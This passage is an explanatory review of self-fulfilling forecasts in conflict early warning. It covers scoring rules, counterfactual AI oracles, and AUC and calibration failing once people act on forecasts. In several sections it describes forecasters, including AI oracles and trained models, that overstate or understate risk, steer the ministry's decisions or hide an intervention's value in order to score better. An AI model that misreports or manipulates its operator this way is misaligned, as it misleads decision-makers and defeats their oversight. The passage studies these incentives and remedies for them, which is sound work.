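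For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the error as small as the operator likes, provided the operator knows a limit on how steeply the risk responds to the forecast. No such limit exists for a cutoff such as the ministry's 55%. The rules also penalize mistakes far more at some probabilities than at others. By their formula, keeping the error within about 0.7 percentage points at a slope of 0.5 makes the penalty for a small misstatement near 67% about 360 times the penalty for the same misstatement near 50%. A model trained on such a rule might learn very little about risks near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has extreme stakes at some probabilities.

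With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When events respond only weakly to the forecast, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the slope of that response. A ministry that asks for the probabilities of peace, scattered clashes and open war therefore cannot make the error as small as it likes by changing the scoring rule.

### Overstating or understating

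Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compares two models of how a forecast changes the risk. In the drift model, the risk moves a fixed fraction of the way from its starting value towards the forecast, as when people who expect inflation rush to buy and push prices up. In the reversion model, a confident forecast pulls the risk towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate looks certain to win. Chan counts a forecast as honest if it matches the risk before anyone hears the forecast, and shows that no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast optimal in either model unless that risk is 0%, 50% or 100%.

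Suppose the risk starts at 80%. If it moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast, the forecaster gets its best Brier score by overstating the risk at 90%, which raises it to 82%. Under reversion, an honest forecast of 80% would lower the risk to about 69%, but the forecaster scores best by understating the risk at about 68%, which lowers it only to 76%. In both cases, the forecaster keeps the risk further from 50% than an honest forecast would.

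A conflict warning could make conflict more or less likely, and an evaluator who doesn't know which cannot correct for steering by adding or subtracting a few points. None of the standard scoring rules is a safe choice either. In Chan's simulations, the Brier score kept forecasts closer to the truth than the logarithmic score did under reversion, but no rule was consistently best under drift.

Chan proposes auditing the forecaster and fining it for misreporting. In the drift example, a fine equal to the squared misstatement would cut the overstatement from 10 points to 3.75. Larger fines would shrink it further but never to zero, because the fine for a very small misstatement is negligible. Replacing the accuracy score with flat pay and keeping the fine would make honesty optimal. However, the auditor would need to measure how far the forecast was from the original risk, which is hard after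 people have acted. Chan also concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### A useful action that looks useless

Asking for a separate forecast for each action can restore a correct answer, but it does not remove the incentive problem. Suppose sending a team would cut the risk from 90% to 50%. The honest conditional forecast is "90% without a team, 50% with one". The ministry sends a team, so the evaluator scores the 50% forecast, which receives a score of 0.25.

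If the forecaster instead reports a 90% chance of violence with or without a team, the ministry sees no reason to send one. The evaluator then scores the forecast for districts without a team, giving a score of 0.09, and 90 of every 100 districts turn violent instead of 50. The forecaster appears perfectly calibrated, and its false claim that teams are useless is never tested because no team is sent.

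Misreporting can also cause needless interventions. Suppose sending a team would cut the risk from 30% to 20%, which the ministry considers too little to justify the cost. A forecaster that reports "60% without a team, 20% with one" gets the team sent and receives an expected Brier score of 0.16 instead of 0.21, where lower is better. Again, the evaluator can check only the accurate 20% forecast, because the team was sent.

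Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010, as Hudson recounts, that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "peace" and "violence" would change nothing. Suppose these are the only two outcomes, and one district has a 90% risk of violence and another has a 10% risk. Symmetry means that correct forecasts for the two districts have the same expected score. Strict propriety means that reporting 50% for both would score lower, on average, than reporting their true risks. But because the average risk is 50%, the average score from reporting 50% for both equals the expected score of a correct 50% forecast. A correct forecast for a district at 90% risk therefore has a higher expected score than one for a district at 50%.

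Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for ordinary scoring rules. If the operator can't restrict how forecasts lead to actions, the forecaster may gain by misstating even the number that the evaluator will check. For example, a ministry might keep its staff out of any district where the forecast risk with a team exceeds 25%. Suppose the true risks are 50% without a team and 30% with one. An honest forecast keeps the team away and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Reporting the second risk as 25% brings the team in and improves the expected score to 0.2125, but exposes the staff to more danger than the ministry meant to accept.

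### Acting at random and reweighting

Othman and Sandholm's result assumes that the ministry always takes the action that looks best. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) drop that assumption in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. In their method, the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, draws one at random, and divides the score by the probability of drawing that action.

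Suppose the ministry takes the better-looking action in 90% of districts and the other action in 10%. The table compares the honest forecaster with one that reports 90% for both actions. The second forecaster's reports lead the ministry to favour staying at home.

| | "90% without a team, 50% with one" | "90% either way" |
|---|---|---|
| Districts that get a team | 90% | 10% |
| Expected Brier score, unweighted | 0.234 | 0.122 |
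| Expected Brier score, reweighted | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Randomising alone doesn't stop the false forecast from winning on the unweighted score, because the ministry rarely tests it. With reweighting, each of the few districts that get a team counts ten times, and the expected total is the same as if the evaluator had tested both halves of every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare the ministry to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question per exam. Students will answer all the questions carefully only if every question has some chance of being marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

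Chen and colleagues also prove that a market of forecasters can reward honesty only if every action has some chance of being taken. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the ministry never takes, the same report would always get them the same payoff, so no score could reward both for honesty. There are some exceptions when there is only one forecaster, but the researchers consider them unlikely to be useful.

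This method requires the ministry to sometimes do the wrong thing on purpose. In this example, it leaves 10 of every 100 districts without a team, which adds about four outbreaks. It could leave out only one district in 100, but each such district would then be weighted by 100 in the score, which would depend heavily on a few outcomes. Hudson adds that people often cannot credibly commit to a sufficiently bad action, however small its probability. This objection is strong when the action would mean abandoning a town to a likely massacre, but weaker when there are too few teams for every district, since the ministry has to leave some out anyway.

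### Paying for peace

An operator that won't randomise its actions can stop treating outcomes symmetrically and reward the forecaster when the outcome it wants occurs. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that the scoring rules that reward the best recommendation amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the decision-maker's success, so that it gains from recommending the best action. If the decision-maker offers shares at a range of prices, the number the forecaster buys also indicates how well it expects that action to turn out.

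When peace is worth 1 and violence 0, their simplest rule amounts to the Brier score plus a penalty of 1 for every outbreak. With a team that cuts the risk from 90% to 50%, the honest forecaster now has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, while the one that calls the team useless gets a worse score of 0.09 + 0.90 = 0.99. With a penalty of only 0.5, however, a team that cut the risk from 100% to 90% would worsen the forecaster's score from 0.50 to 0.54.

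A scoring rule that always rewards recommending the best action can also reward honesty about that action's expected value to the operator, but not about other features of the outcome. For example, if the ministry considers a riot and a border clash equally bad, the forecaster gains nothing by distinguishing between them in the forecast.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the operator's options are never too close in value. The forecaster receives the operator's payoff plus a small bonus for accuracy, and the largest possible bonus must be smaller than the gap between any two actions, so it must shrink as the actions get closer in value. Suppose a team costs the equivalent of 0.36 outbreaks. Sending it is worth 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14, compared with 0.10 for not sending it, so the bonus must stay below 0.04. With a bonus of up to 0.3, the forecaster would do better by calling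 the team useless.

The operator also has to put a value on everything it cares about. If the formula counted outbreaks but ignored the cost of teams, the forecaster would gain from recommending a team even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Hudson regards this need to specify values as the main weakness of paying by results. Paying by results also makes evaluation harder, because it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate about the action the ministry doesn't take. The ministry may get good advice without learning whether the forecaster's estimate of the risk without action was right.

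Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that when there are several forecasters, none should be allowed to bet against the decision-maker's success. In conflict forecasting, this would rule out paying anyone when violence breaks out, as ordinary prediction markets on war do.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues offer another remedy, which is to score only the calibration term and leave out the term for how mixed the outcomes were. For *n* districts with the same action and the same forecast *f*, of which a share *p̂* turn violent, their estimate of the calibration term is

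(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance. If the forecast with a team is 50% and 8 of 20 districts turn violent, the result is 0.01 − 0.0126. This is slightly below zero, so the forecaster isn't penalized for a miss of this size.

A forecaster scored this way neither gains nor loses by turning a 50% risk into a 90% one. The forecasts "90% without a team, 50% with one" and "90% either way" both have an expected score of zero, because each is right about the risk under the action that follows it. The method also needs at least two comparable cases for each action, which is a problem for forecasts of rare events such as civil wars. It also assumes that a correct forecast exists. If the forecaster may give only one number under the 55% rule, the calibration penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 60% and 0.0025 for a forecast of 55%, so the forecaster still scores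 better by understating the risk.

Hudson instead makes two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the scores always add up to zero. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose two forecasters both report 90% with or without a team. If one switches to the honest "90% without a team, 50% with one", the ministry sends a team. The honest forecaster then beats its rival by 0.16, with a Brier score of 0.25 against 0.41. It is therefore not stable for both forecasters to call the team useless. A forecaster also gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because its rival benefits just as much.

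Hudson proves that with this set-up the ministry takes its best action, and that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can do this. He also trained small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded them for influencing the choice. Without the zero-sum score, the models became very accurate about the actions chosen but less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy improved for all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

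The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters make honest mistakes, so a ministry that always believes the most optimistic forecast will tend to choose actions that a forecaster has overrated. If there are two forecasters, the ministry can average their forecasts instead. But competition does little to expose errors that both forecasters share, and shared errors are likely if developers train them on the same conflict data.

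### Scoring only the warnings nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring forecasts only when nobody has read them, so they can't influence the events they are scored against. It describes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that only answers questions and whose answers each have a small chance of "erasure". If an answer is erased, nobody sees it and an automated system later scores it against events. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. It therefore does best to give the answer that would be correct if nobody read it.

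For the ministry's districts, that answer is 60%, the risk of an outbreak if the ministry doesn't act. In cases where the ministry doesn't read the forecast, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and a forecast of 55% has a worse one, 0.2425, so understating the risk no longer improves the expected score. If the ministry received 95 of every 100 warnings, withholding the other five would lead to about 1.5 extra outbreaks, compared with 30 from a forecaster that steers the ministry's decisions.

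Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from unread predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the ones people read. An evaluator who scored only the predictions people read would have marked the network down even though it was working as designed.

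However, honesty improves the expected score only slightly in the unread cases, from 0.2425 to 0.24. An evaluator would need about 1,500 unread warnings from independent districts for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the ministry withheld 5% of warnings, collecting that many would take about 30,000 forecasts. The scheme can catch large misstatements with far fewer.

Withheld warnings must also not influence what officials do. If officials can guess a missing forecast from the warnings for neighbouring districts, they may act on it anyway. A second forecasting system causes the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people respond to a withheld answer by asking another oracle, the first oracle's best answer will reflect the second one's effect. Two agencies that warn the same ministry would therefore have to withhold their warnings in the same districts. *Underspecification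 of Oracle AI* likewise cautions that the safety of counterfactual oracles depends on the exact counterfactual and on how several oracles interact.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. No real district would have to go without a warning, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model represented a world where nobody read them.

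Even a perfect counterfactual oracle would give only the 60% in "60% without a team, 30% with one". To check the 30%, the ministry would still have to send teams to some districts for reasons unrelated to their risk.

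## Why accuracy after deployment can mislead, and scoring by cost instead

A simpler test than withholding warnings or sending teams at random is to check whether the forecaster stays accurate after deployment. This is common advice to hospitals that use models to forecast how patients will fare. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this check can mislead, because a model's discrimination (how well it separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients) can hold steady or even improve when the model harms patients, and can worsen when it helps them.

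They begin with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted chances. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients then die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

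### Thirty fewer outbreaks and a worse AUC

Take 200 districts, half with a no-action risk of 60% and half with one of 20%, and a forecaster who gets both right. When there are only two forecasts and the higher one counts as a warning, the AUC follows from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

AUC = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2.

If nobody acts, 80 districts see an outbreak, 60 of them in the dangerous half. The hit rate is 60/80, or 75%, the false alarm rate is 40/120, or 33%, and the AUC is 0.71. If the ministry sends a team to every dangerous district and halves the risk there, outbreaks fall from 80 to 50. The hit rate drops to 30/50, or 60%, the false alarm rate rises to 70/150, or 47%, and the AUC falls to 0.57.

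Suppose instead that the warnings go to a government that cracks down and raises the risk in the dangerous districts from 60% to 80%. There are then 100 outbreaks, and the AUC is 0.80. Anyone choosing between the two responses by AUC would pick the crackdown.

The cancer centre's mistake could also happen in conflict work. Suppose the ministry starts with teams in all 200 districts, and the teams keep the risk at 30% in the dangerous half and 20% in the calm half. When money runs short, the ministry withdraws from the districts with the higher forecast risk because its work there looks futile. The risk in those districts goes back up to 60%, outbreaks rise from 50 to 80, and the AUC rises from 0.57 to 0.71.

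In each of these cases only one half of the districts gets different treatment, so any change in the AUC must come from that half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use this fact to work out when a change means harm. Applied to outbreaks of violence, their result looks like this:

| Teams before the forecasts | Teams once the ministry uses the forecasts | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
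| Nowhere | Only where risk is high | Harm | Benefit |
| Everywhere | Only where risk is high | Benefit | Harm |
| Nowhere | Only where risk is low | Benefit | Harm |
| Everywhere | Only where risk is low | Harm | Benefit |

If teams lower the risk wherever they go, a ministry that reserves them for high-risk districts will always see the AUC fall. If it had no teams before, outbreaks will fall too. But the AUC can also fall when outbreaks rise. Suppose the ministry had teams everywhere, with a risk of 60% in half the districts and 20% in the other half, and used the forecasts to withdraw teams from the lower-risk half. If the risk there rose to 40%, there would be 20 more outbreaks for every 100 districts in that half, and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60.

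Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations. Harmful deployments arose without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Their table is meant for reviewing models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper test. For new models, they prefer a trial that randomly decides which doctors can see the forecasts.

### Calibrated before, calibrated after, and useless

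Calibration is no more reliable a guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both on the old data and after people start acting on its predictions, then using it did not change outcomes, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

For example, if 60 of the 100 districts with a 60% forecast turned violent before the ministry used the forecasts, and 60 turn violent afterwards, the teams achieved nothing on balance. More generally, if the same number of districts get each forecast and nothing else has changed, good calibration in both periods means the same number of outbreaks in both. But in a more varied group, the teams may have changed the risk in individual districts without changing the total. They might lower the risk to 30% in 50 of those districts and raise it to 90% in the other 50, and the 60% forecast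 would still look perfectly calibrated.

The theorem doesn't imply that every forecast calibrated after deployment is bad. For example, the self-consistent forecast of 50% under the ministry's gradual rule would have failed the earlier test, because 60% of the districts turned violent when nobody acted.

### Which assumptions survive outside the hospital

The proofs cover a simple case with one treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, one yes-or-no outcome, and one yes-or-no characteristic that the model uses. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they decide whom to treat by applying a threshold to the model's predictions, while the mix of patients and the effects of treatment stay the same.

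A yes-or-no outcome suits forecasts of outbreaks, but not forecasts of the number of deaths. A threshold suits the automatic triggers some aid agencies use, but not decisions left to officials' discretion. Conflict models use far more than one characteristic, which makes the table harder to apply but doesn't remove the problem.

The assumption least likely to hold is that every country got the same treatment before. Peacekeeping already concentrates on countries with recent violence, where conflict is easiest to predict, as Mueller and Rauh (2021) observe in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. International Monetary Fund (IMF) lending programmes also cluster in high-risk countries, according to *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an IMF working paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024).

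Suppose the ministry already had teams in the calm half of the districts and uses the forecasts to move them to the dangerous half. If the risk falls from 60% to 30% in the dangerous half and rises from 20% to 30% in the calm half, there are 20 fewer outbreaks and the AUC drops to 0.50. If the risk falls only to 50% in the dangerous half and rises to 40% in the calm half, there are 10 more outbreaks and the AUC drops to 0.55. Because the move changes the risk in both halves, the evaluator can no longer tell from the direction of the AUC whether it reduced or increased outbreaks.

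The underlying risks also change. If a ceasefire collapses and the no-action risk in some districts doubles from 40% to 80%, teams that halve the risk will bring it back to 40%. The old forecast of 40% will then look calibrated both before and after the collapse, even though the teams prevented 40 outbreaks per 100 districts. Prevention also changes which cases are high-risk, because a country where an outbreak was prevented lacks the recent violence that would have put it in that group the following year.

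The table is therefore most useful over a short period, for a new programme in an area where little was being done before. The advice not to trust the AUC or calibration alone applies much more widely, because a single counterexample is enough to show that they can mislead.

### Teaching a model that rescued places were safe

An operator who sees the AUC fall from 0.71 to 0.57 will probably want to retrain the model on recent data. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain how this can undo the good the model did. The first model learns *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of the outcome given what the forecaster knows about a case. Its replacement learns

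*P*(*Y* | *X*, do(*F*)),

the same probability after people have reacted to the old forecast *F*. If the operator then switches off the old model and uses the new one in its place, the reactions that kept the risk down may stop.

Their simplest example is flu vaccination. A high forecast risk leads to mass vaccination, few people fall ill, and a model trained on that season's data makes vaccination look unnecessary. They also describe a score that correctly links a drug to emergency hospital admissions. Doctors take patients off the drug and admissions fall. The next model pairs the original prescriptions with the improved outcomes, so it underestimates the drug's danger.

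Suppose the dangerous half of the districts are those where markets have closed. Before anyone acts, the risk of an outbreak is 60% in those districts and 20% in the others, so the odds are six times as high. After the teams halve the risk in those districts to 30%, the odds are only 1.7 times as high. The retrained model will treat closed markets as a weak sign of an outbreak.

The more effective the teams are, the more the retrained model underestimates the risk that the dangerous districts would face without them. Suppose the teams cut the risk in those districts from 60% to 10%, so that total outbreaks fall from 80 to 30. The retrained model then ranks those districts as the safest in the country. If the ministry has only 100 teams and sends them where the new forecasts are highest, it will move them all to the calm districts. If the teams reduced risk by the same proportion there, there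 would be about 3 outbreaks in the calm districts and 60 in the dangerous ones, for a total of 63 instead of 30.

Effective teams can also stop an operator from adopting a better model, as Liley and colleagues show. Suppose the ministry's old model forecast 40% for every district, which was too low to send any teams, and had a Brier score of 0.24. The new model distinguishes the dangerous half of the districts from the safer half, and would score 0.20 if nobody acted on it. But once the teams have cut the risk in the dangerous half to 10%, it scores 0.25 and its AUC is 0.40. Both measures make it look worse than the old model, which couldn't distinguish between districts, even though the new model helped to prevent 50 outbreaks.

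Repeated retraining can make forecasts settle down or swing back and forth, as they did under the 55% rule. Liley and colleagues prove that if higher scores always bring more action, and more action always lowers the risk, each kind of case has exactly one score that retraining could settle on. They also show that acting on these scores is generally not the best use of a limited budget, so forecasts that have settled may not point to the places where action would do most good.

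An operator can instead record the interventions and include them in the model. Pooling equal amounts of old and new data without that record would give the dangerous districts a risk of 45%, which is wrong both with and without a team. Recording the teams lets the model estimate the two risks separately, at 60% without a team and 30% with one. But if the ministry now sends a team to every dangerous district, the 60% estimate comes entirely from old data. Liley and colleagues point out that it is then hard to know whether an old forecast has gone wrong because the world changed or because people acted on it.

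They also suggest a hold-out set of cases for which nobody calculates the score. If these cases are chosen at random, this works like a clinical trial, but it has the same drawback as withholding an oracle's warnings.

A less familiar proposal is to keep using the old model and add the new one on top. The ministry still sends a team because of the old forecast of 60%, then uses the new forecast of 30% to judge the remaining risk and decide whether to send a second team. This keeps it from mistaking a district that the first team made safer for one that never needed help. However, repeatedly adding models this way pushes every case towards the same level of risk, regardless of cost, and Liley and colleagues found that it can also produce chaotic forecasts.

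Nobody knows how badly retraining has distorted real conflict models. Mueller and Rauh's model learns from data going back to 1989, when nobody had its forecasts to act on, so responses to its own warnings have probably distorted it little so far. Preventive action taken for other reasons may have distorted it more. Mueller and colleagues report that after governments adopted power-sharing agreements, forecasts for the following year were systematically too pessimistic. A model trained on those peaceful months without data on the agreements may wrongly learn that other features those countries shared predict peace.

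### What a warning saves

If a forecaster's accuracy can fall because its warnings worked, it makes sense to grade it on what the warnings save. Mueller and Rauh set out a simple way to do this for country-level forecasts made one month ahead:

1. Rank all countries currently at peace by their forecast risk.
2. Choose a cutoff, and intervene in every country above it.
3. Use the model's past performance to count the hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences at that cutoff.
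4. Give each of the four a cost, and add them up.
5. Repeat for other cutoffs, and choose the cheapest.

They assume that an outbreak costs *D* = $100 billion in total, an intervention costs *I* = $1 billion a month, and peace costs nothing. They try 25% and 5% for *p*, the probability that an intervention succeeds.

| | Cost | If *p* = 25% | If *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | (1 − *p*)*D* + *I* | $76 billion | $96 billion |
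| False alarm | *I* | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Miss | *D* | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Correct silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with never intervening, the saving is therefore

*p* × *D* × (number of hits) − *I* × (number of warnings).

A false alarm costs a hundredth as much as a miss, so the ministry should tolerate many false alarms. Suppose a country's risk of conflict is *q*, an intervention costs *I* and works with probability *p*, and a conflict does *D* in damage. Intervening then saves *q* × *p* × *D* on average, so it is worth the cost when *q* is above *I*/(*pD*). That threshold is 4% if a quarter of interventions work and 20% if one in twenty does. Mueller and Rauh tested cutoffs on their model's actual forecasts and found that the cheapest were very close to these, at 4.7% and just under 20%. The forecasts would have led to about 25 interventions a month with the more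 effective policy and about 10 with the less effective one.

Over the test period, from January 2005 to August 2020, the estimated saving is $13 trillion if interventions are effective and $1 trillion if they are not. A rough calculation explains the larger figure. Twenty-five interventions a month for 188 months is 4,700 interventions, which would cost $4.7 trillion. About 16% of them, or some 750, would have come just before an outbreak. Stopping a quarter of those outbreaks would save nearly $19 trillion, or about $14 trillion after subtracting the cost of the interventions.

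In the 200 districts, the method ranks the helpful response above the harmful one, whereas the AUC ranked them the other way round. Suppose a team costs a tenth as much as an outbreak. Measured in outbreaks, the total cost falls from 80 to 60 when teams halve the risk (50 outbreaks plus 100 teams at 0.1 each). It rises to 110 if a crackdown that costs the same raises the risk.

### How much of the trillion is assumption

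Nobody measured *p*. Mueller and Rauh say good estimates of the cost and effectiveness of prevention are hard to find, and they chose their values to illustrate the trade-off. If only one intervention in a hundred worked, the break-even risk would be 100%, and the ministry would save nothing even with a perfect forecaster.

Which forecaster scores better can depend on the choice of *p*. Suppose one forecaster issues 214 warnings and catches 18 outbreaks, while a more cautious one issues 40 and catches 10. With Mueller and Rauh's costs and a *p* of 25%, the first saves $236 billion and the second $210 billion. With a *p* of 5%, the first loses $124 billion and the second saves $10 billion. An operator that doesn't know how well its interventions work therefore can't use the costs to choose between the two forecasters.

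The figure of $100 billion per outbreak deserves at least as much suspicion. Mueller and Rauh cite a World Bank estimate that Syria lost $226 billion of output in the first six years of its civil war, which they note is only part of the total cost. Their forecasts count any month with at least one death as conflict, so a single fatal attack after a quiet month is an outbreak and is assigned nearly half the cost of Syria's six years of lost output. Almost 90% of outbreaks in their data also come within two years of earlier violence, so the framework can count the full cost of the same war several times. If the average outbreak cost $10 billion instead, interventions that work a quarter of the time would save more than they cost only where the risk was above 40%, and those that work one time in twenty would never do so.

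The journal version of *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* repeats both savings figures in its abstract and attributes them to a "stylized model", which is a fair description. The model shows convincingly that a ministry should accept many false alarms if outbreaks are very expensive and interventions fairly cheap, but it gives much weaker support to any specific savings estimate in the trillions.

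The framework also treats every hit as an outbreak that would certainly have happened without the intervention. This is partly reasonable for the test period, because Mueller and Rauh planned to publish their forecasts only from 2021 and nobody could have acted on them earlier. The outcomes therefore reflect the risk when nobody acts on these warnings. But they also reflect all the prevention that was happening anyway, so *p* has to mean the effect of additional action.

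Existing prevention efforts can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. The model flagged Lesotho during its 2014 political crisis, when there was gunfire in what people called a coup attempt, but the conflict data record no deadly outbreak. If mediators helped keep that crisis from turning deadly, the framework still counts the warning as $1 billion wasted.

Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that their method works only if forecasts perform the same once people know about them. They mention the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data may not hold once policymakers rely on them. An operator who recalculated the savings each year from new outcomes would count every successful intervention as a false alarm and conclude that they should intervene less.

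### From a ministry's model to $103 per dollar

The same line of research produced a tool for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which funded it. The tool combines conflict forecasts with a simulation of the costs and benefits of intervening. The Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict* announced that the ministry had access to it. Its intended uses include choosing priority countries and helping country experts identify critical periods. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, by Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri, uses simulations to estimate that stronger prevention would lower expected costs by $26 billion a month, including $630 million for the UK, but nobody has observed these savings.

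In *If You Only Have a Hammer*, Rauh, Seimon and colleagues (2024) extend the earlier framework beyond a single month. In their model, a policymaker can act early to prevent conflict or late to de-escalate it. They estimate that using a forecast is worth more than 60% of a country's GDP. They also find that a policymaker who can de-escalate later has less reason to prevent conflict now.

In a paper for the IMF, Mueller and colleagues use a statistical model to sort each country, month by month, into one of 12 stages based on the forecasts, from stable peace to intense violence. They then count how often countries moved from each stage to every other between 2000 and 2023. In a simplified version with four stages, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being there three months later and a 2% chance of being at high risk.

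The cost of each stage includes lost growth, deaths, displacement and aid. A year in the most violent stage is associated with a 9.2% loss of GDP, and each death counts as $900,000. An intervention costs $3 per person per year, plus an amount that grows with the expected number of deaths. It makes a move to a worse stage slightly less likely and a move to a better one slightly more likely. The computer then calculates the best policy for every stage, given that the policymaker can act again later.

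Counting the damage prevented in later periods raises the estimated returns a great deal, because violence tends to last. Suppose a country at war has a 90% chance each quarter of still being at war in the next. An outbreak then lasts ten quarters on average, so preventing one saves ten quarters of damage, and possibly a relapse as well. Mueller and colleagues estimate an average return of $103 per dollar in countries at high risk with recent violence, $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and $27 where violence is already intense. An earlier World Bank estimate was $16. The 2021 framework's figures for effective interventions imply a return of only about $4 per dollar.

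For their headline figures, Mueller and colleagues assumed that interventions succeed 5% of the time. They also tried 2% and 10%, and chose the costs in consultation with policymakers. They say they aimed to illustrate the benefits of looking ahead, not to find the true value of any specific intervention. When each intervention shifts the odds only slightly, the return is roughly proportional to its effectiveness, so a return of $103 at 5% would fall to about $41 at 2%. By the same reasoning, prevention would break even if it worked about once in 2,000 attempts. The conclusion that prevention pays is therefore much more robust than the $103 figure, as long as interventions do at least a little good. The simulations don't include interventions that make violence more likely.

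The return also depends on the assumed price of intervening. The paper's example of a policy with a suitable effect is a large improvement in a government's budget balance, which would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya if donors paid for it. At $10 instead of $3, with the same benefits, a return of $103 would shrink to about $31. That would still be excellent, and such grants have other benefits. But much of the return comes from avoided losses of GDP, and Mueller and colleagues accept that economic decline may cause conflict as well as result from it. With those losses excluded and the most pessimistic assumptions, interventions pay for themselves in only four of the 12 stages.

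Writers who cite the estimate can easily leave out these conditions. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a European Commission workshop, reports that a study with the IMF "found" that $1 of prevention can save up to $103, but doesn't mention the assumed success rate.

The IMF paper's baseline also reflects whatever lenders, mediators and peacekeepers were doing at the time, so it isn't the risk without prevention. Mueller and colleagues say their stages summarise the data "without any claim of causality". Suppose that high-risk countries have a 12% chance of sliding into violence each quarter without a lending programme and a 6% chance with one, and that half of them have one. The average risk in the data would be 9%, but a donor deciding whether to add or end a programme needs to know the 12% and the 6%.

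## How conflict forecasting systems have been validated

Developers of conflict forecasting systems face the same limit as the IMF's economists, because their data show what happened under whatever prevention was going on at the time. They usually validate a model with a backtest, in which they train it on data up to some date, have it forecast the period after, and compare the forecasts with the violence that followed. A backtest shows when a model has merely memorised the past, but the violence used for comparison still reflects any prevention under way at the time.

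### The early systems and their 80%

The US government began sponsoring worldwide forecasts in the 1990s through the State Failure Task Force, now the Political Instability Task Force (PITF). According to Gleditsch's *One without the Other?* (2022), its job was to find out what social science could add to official assessments of conflict and instability. The best-known PITF model, which Jack Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, relied heavily on a country's type of political institutions. Using cases from 1955 to 2003, they reported that it could distinguish countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy.

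That figure comes from comparing countries that became unstable with a sample of countries that did not. If 2% of all countries become unstable each year, a model that classifies 80% of each group correctly would issue about 13 warnings for every correct one.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Competing teams forecast five kinds of crisis, including rebellion, insurgency and ethnic violence, in 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. They built their models on data up to 2004, and DARPA tested them on data from 2005 and 2006. Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme, reported in 2010 that the most successful team had exceeded 80% accuracy. This figure needs caution when crises are rare, because a model can then reach high accuracy by never forecasting one.

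Models look less accurate when judged by how many outbreaks they anticipate. Gleditsch describes a test in which he and two colleagues trained models on data from 1960 to 1999 and forecast the civil wars of the following decade. A model that used standard facts about each country anticipated 4 of the 26 outbreaks. A model that also included inequality between ethnic groups anticipated 8 and missed the other 18.

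Some older scores probably overstate accuracy as well. Gleditsch cites work by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who traced many apparent gains from machine learning in this field to leakage, where information from the test period gets into the training data. This can happen when researchers fill in missing values using the whole dataset. He also cites a 2020 study by Drew Bowlsby and colleagues, who found that many models with good past results do less well on recent years. One possible reason is that the causes of conflict have changed. Successful prevention would also lower a model's accuracy, and the PITF built its models for a government that could act on them, but no evidence links the decline to action on its warnings.

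### The hard problem

Mueller and Rauh put their model, whose forecasts appear on conflictforecast.org, through a stricter test. For every month from February 2005 to August 2020, they trained it only on information available by the month before, then forecast whether armed conflict would kill anyone in each of some 190 countries. They excluded months in which a conflict was already under way, so the test covers only outbreaks. The model combines the topics of more than four million news articles with the number of months since a country's last conflict death, its last month with 50 deaths, and its last month with 500.

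They then scored the same forecasts again, this time only for countries that had gone ten years without a conflict death.

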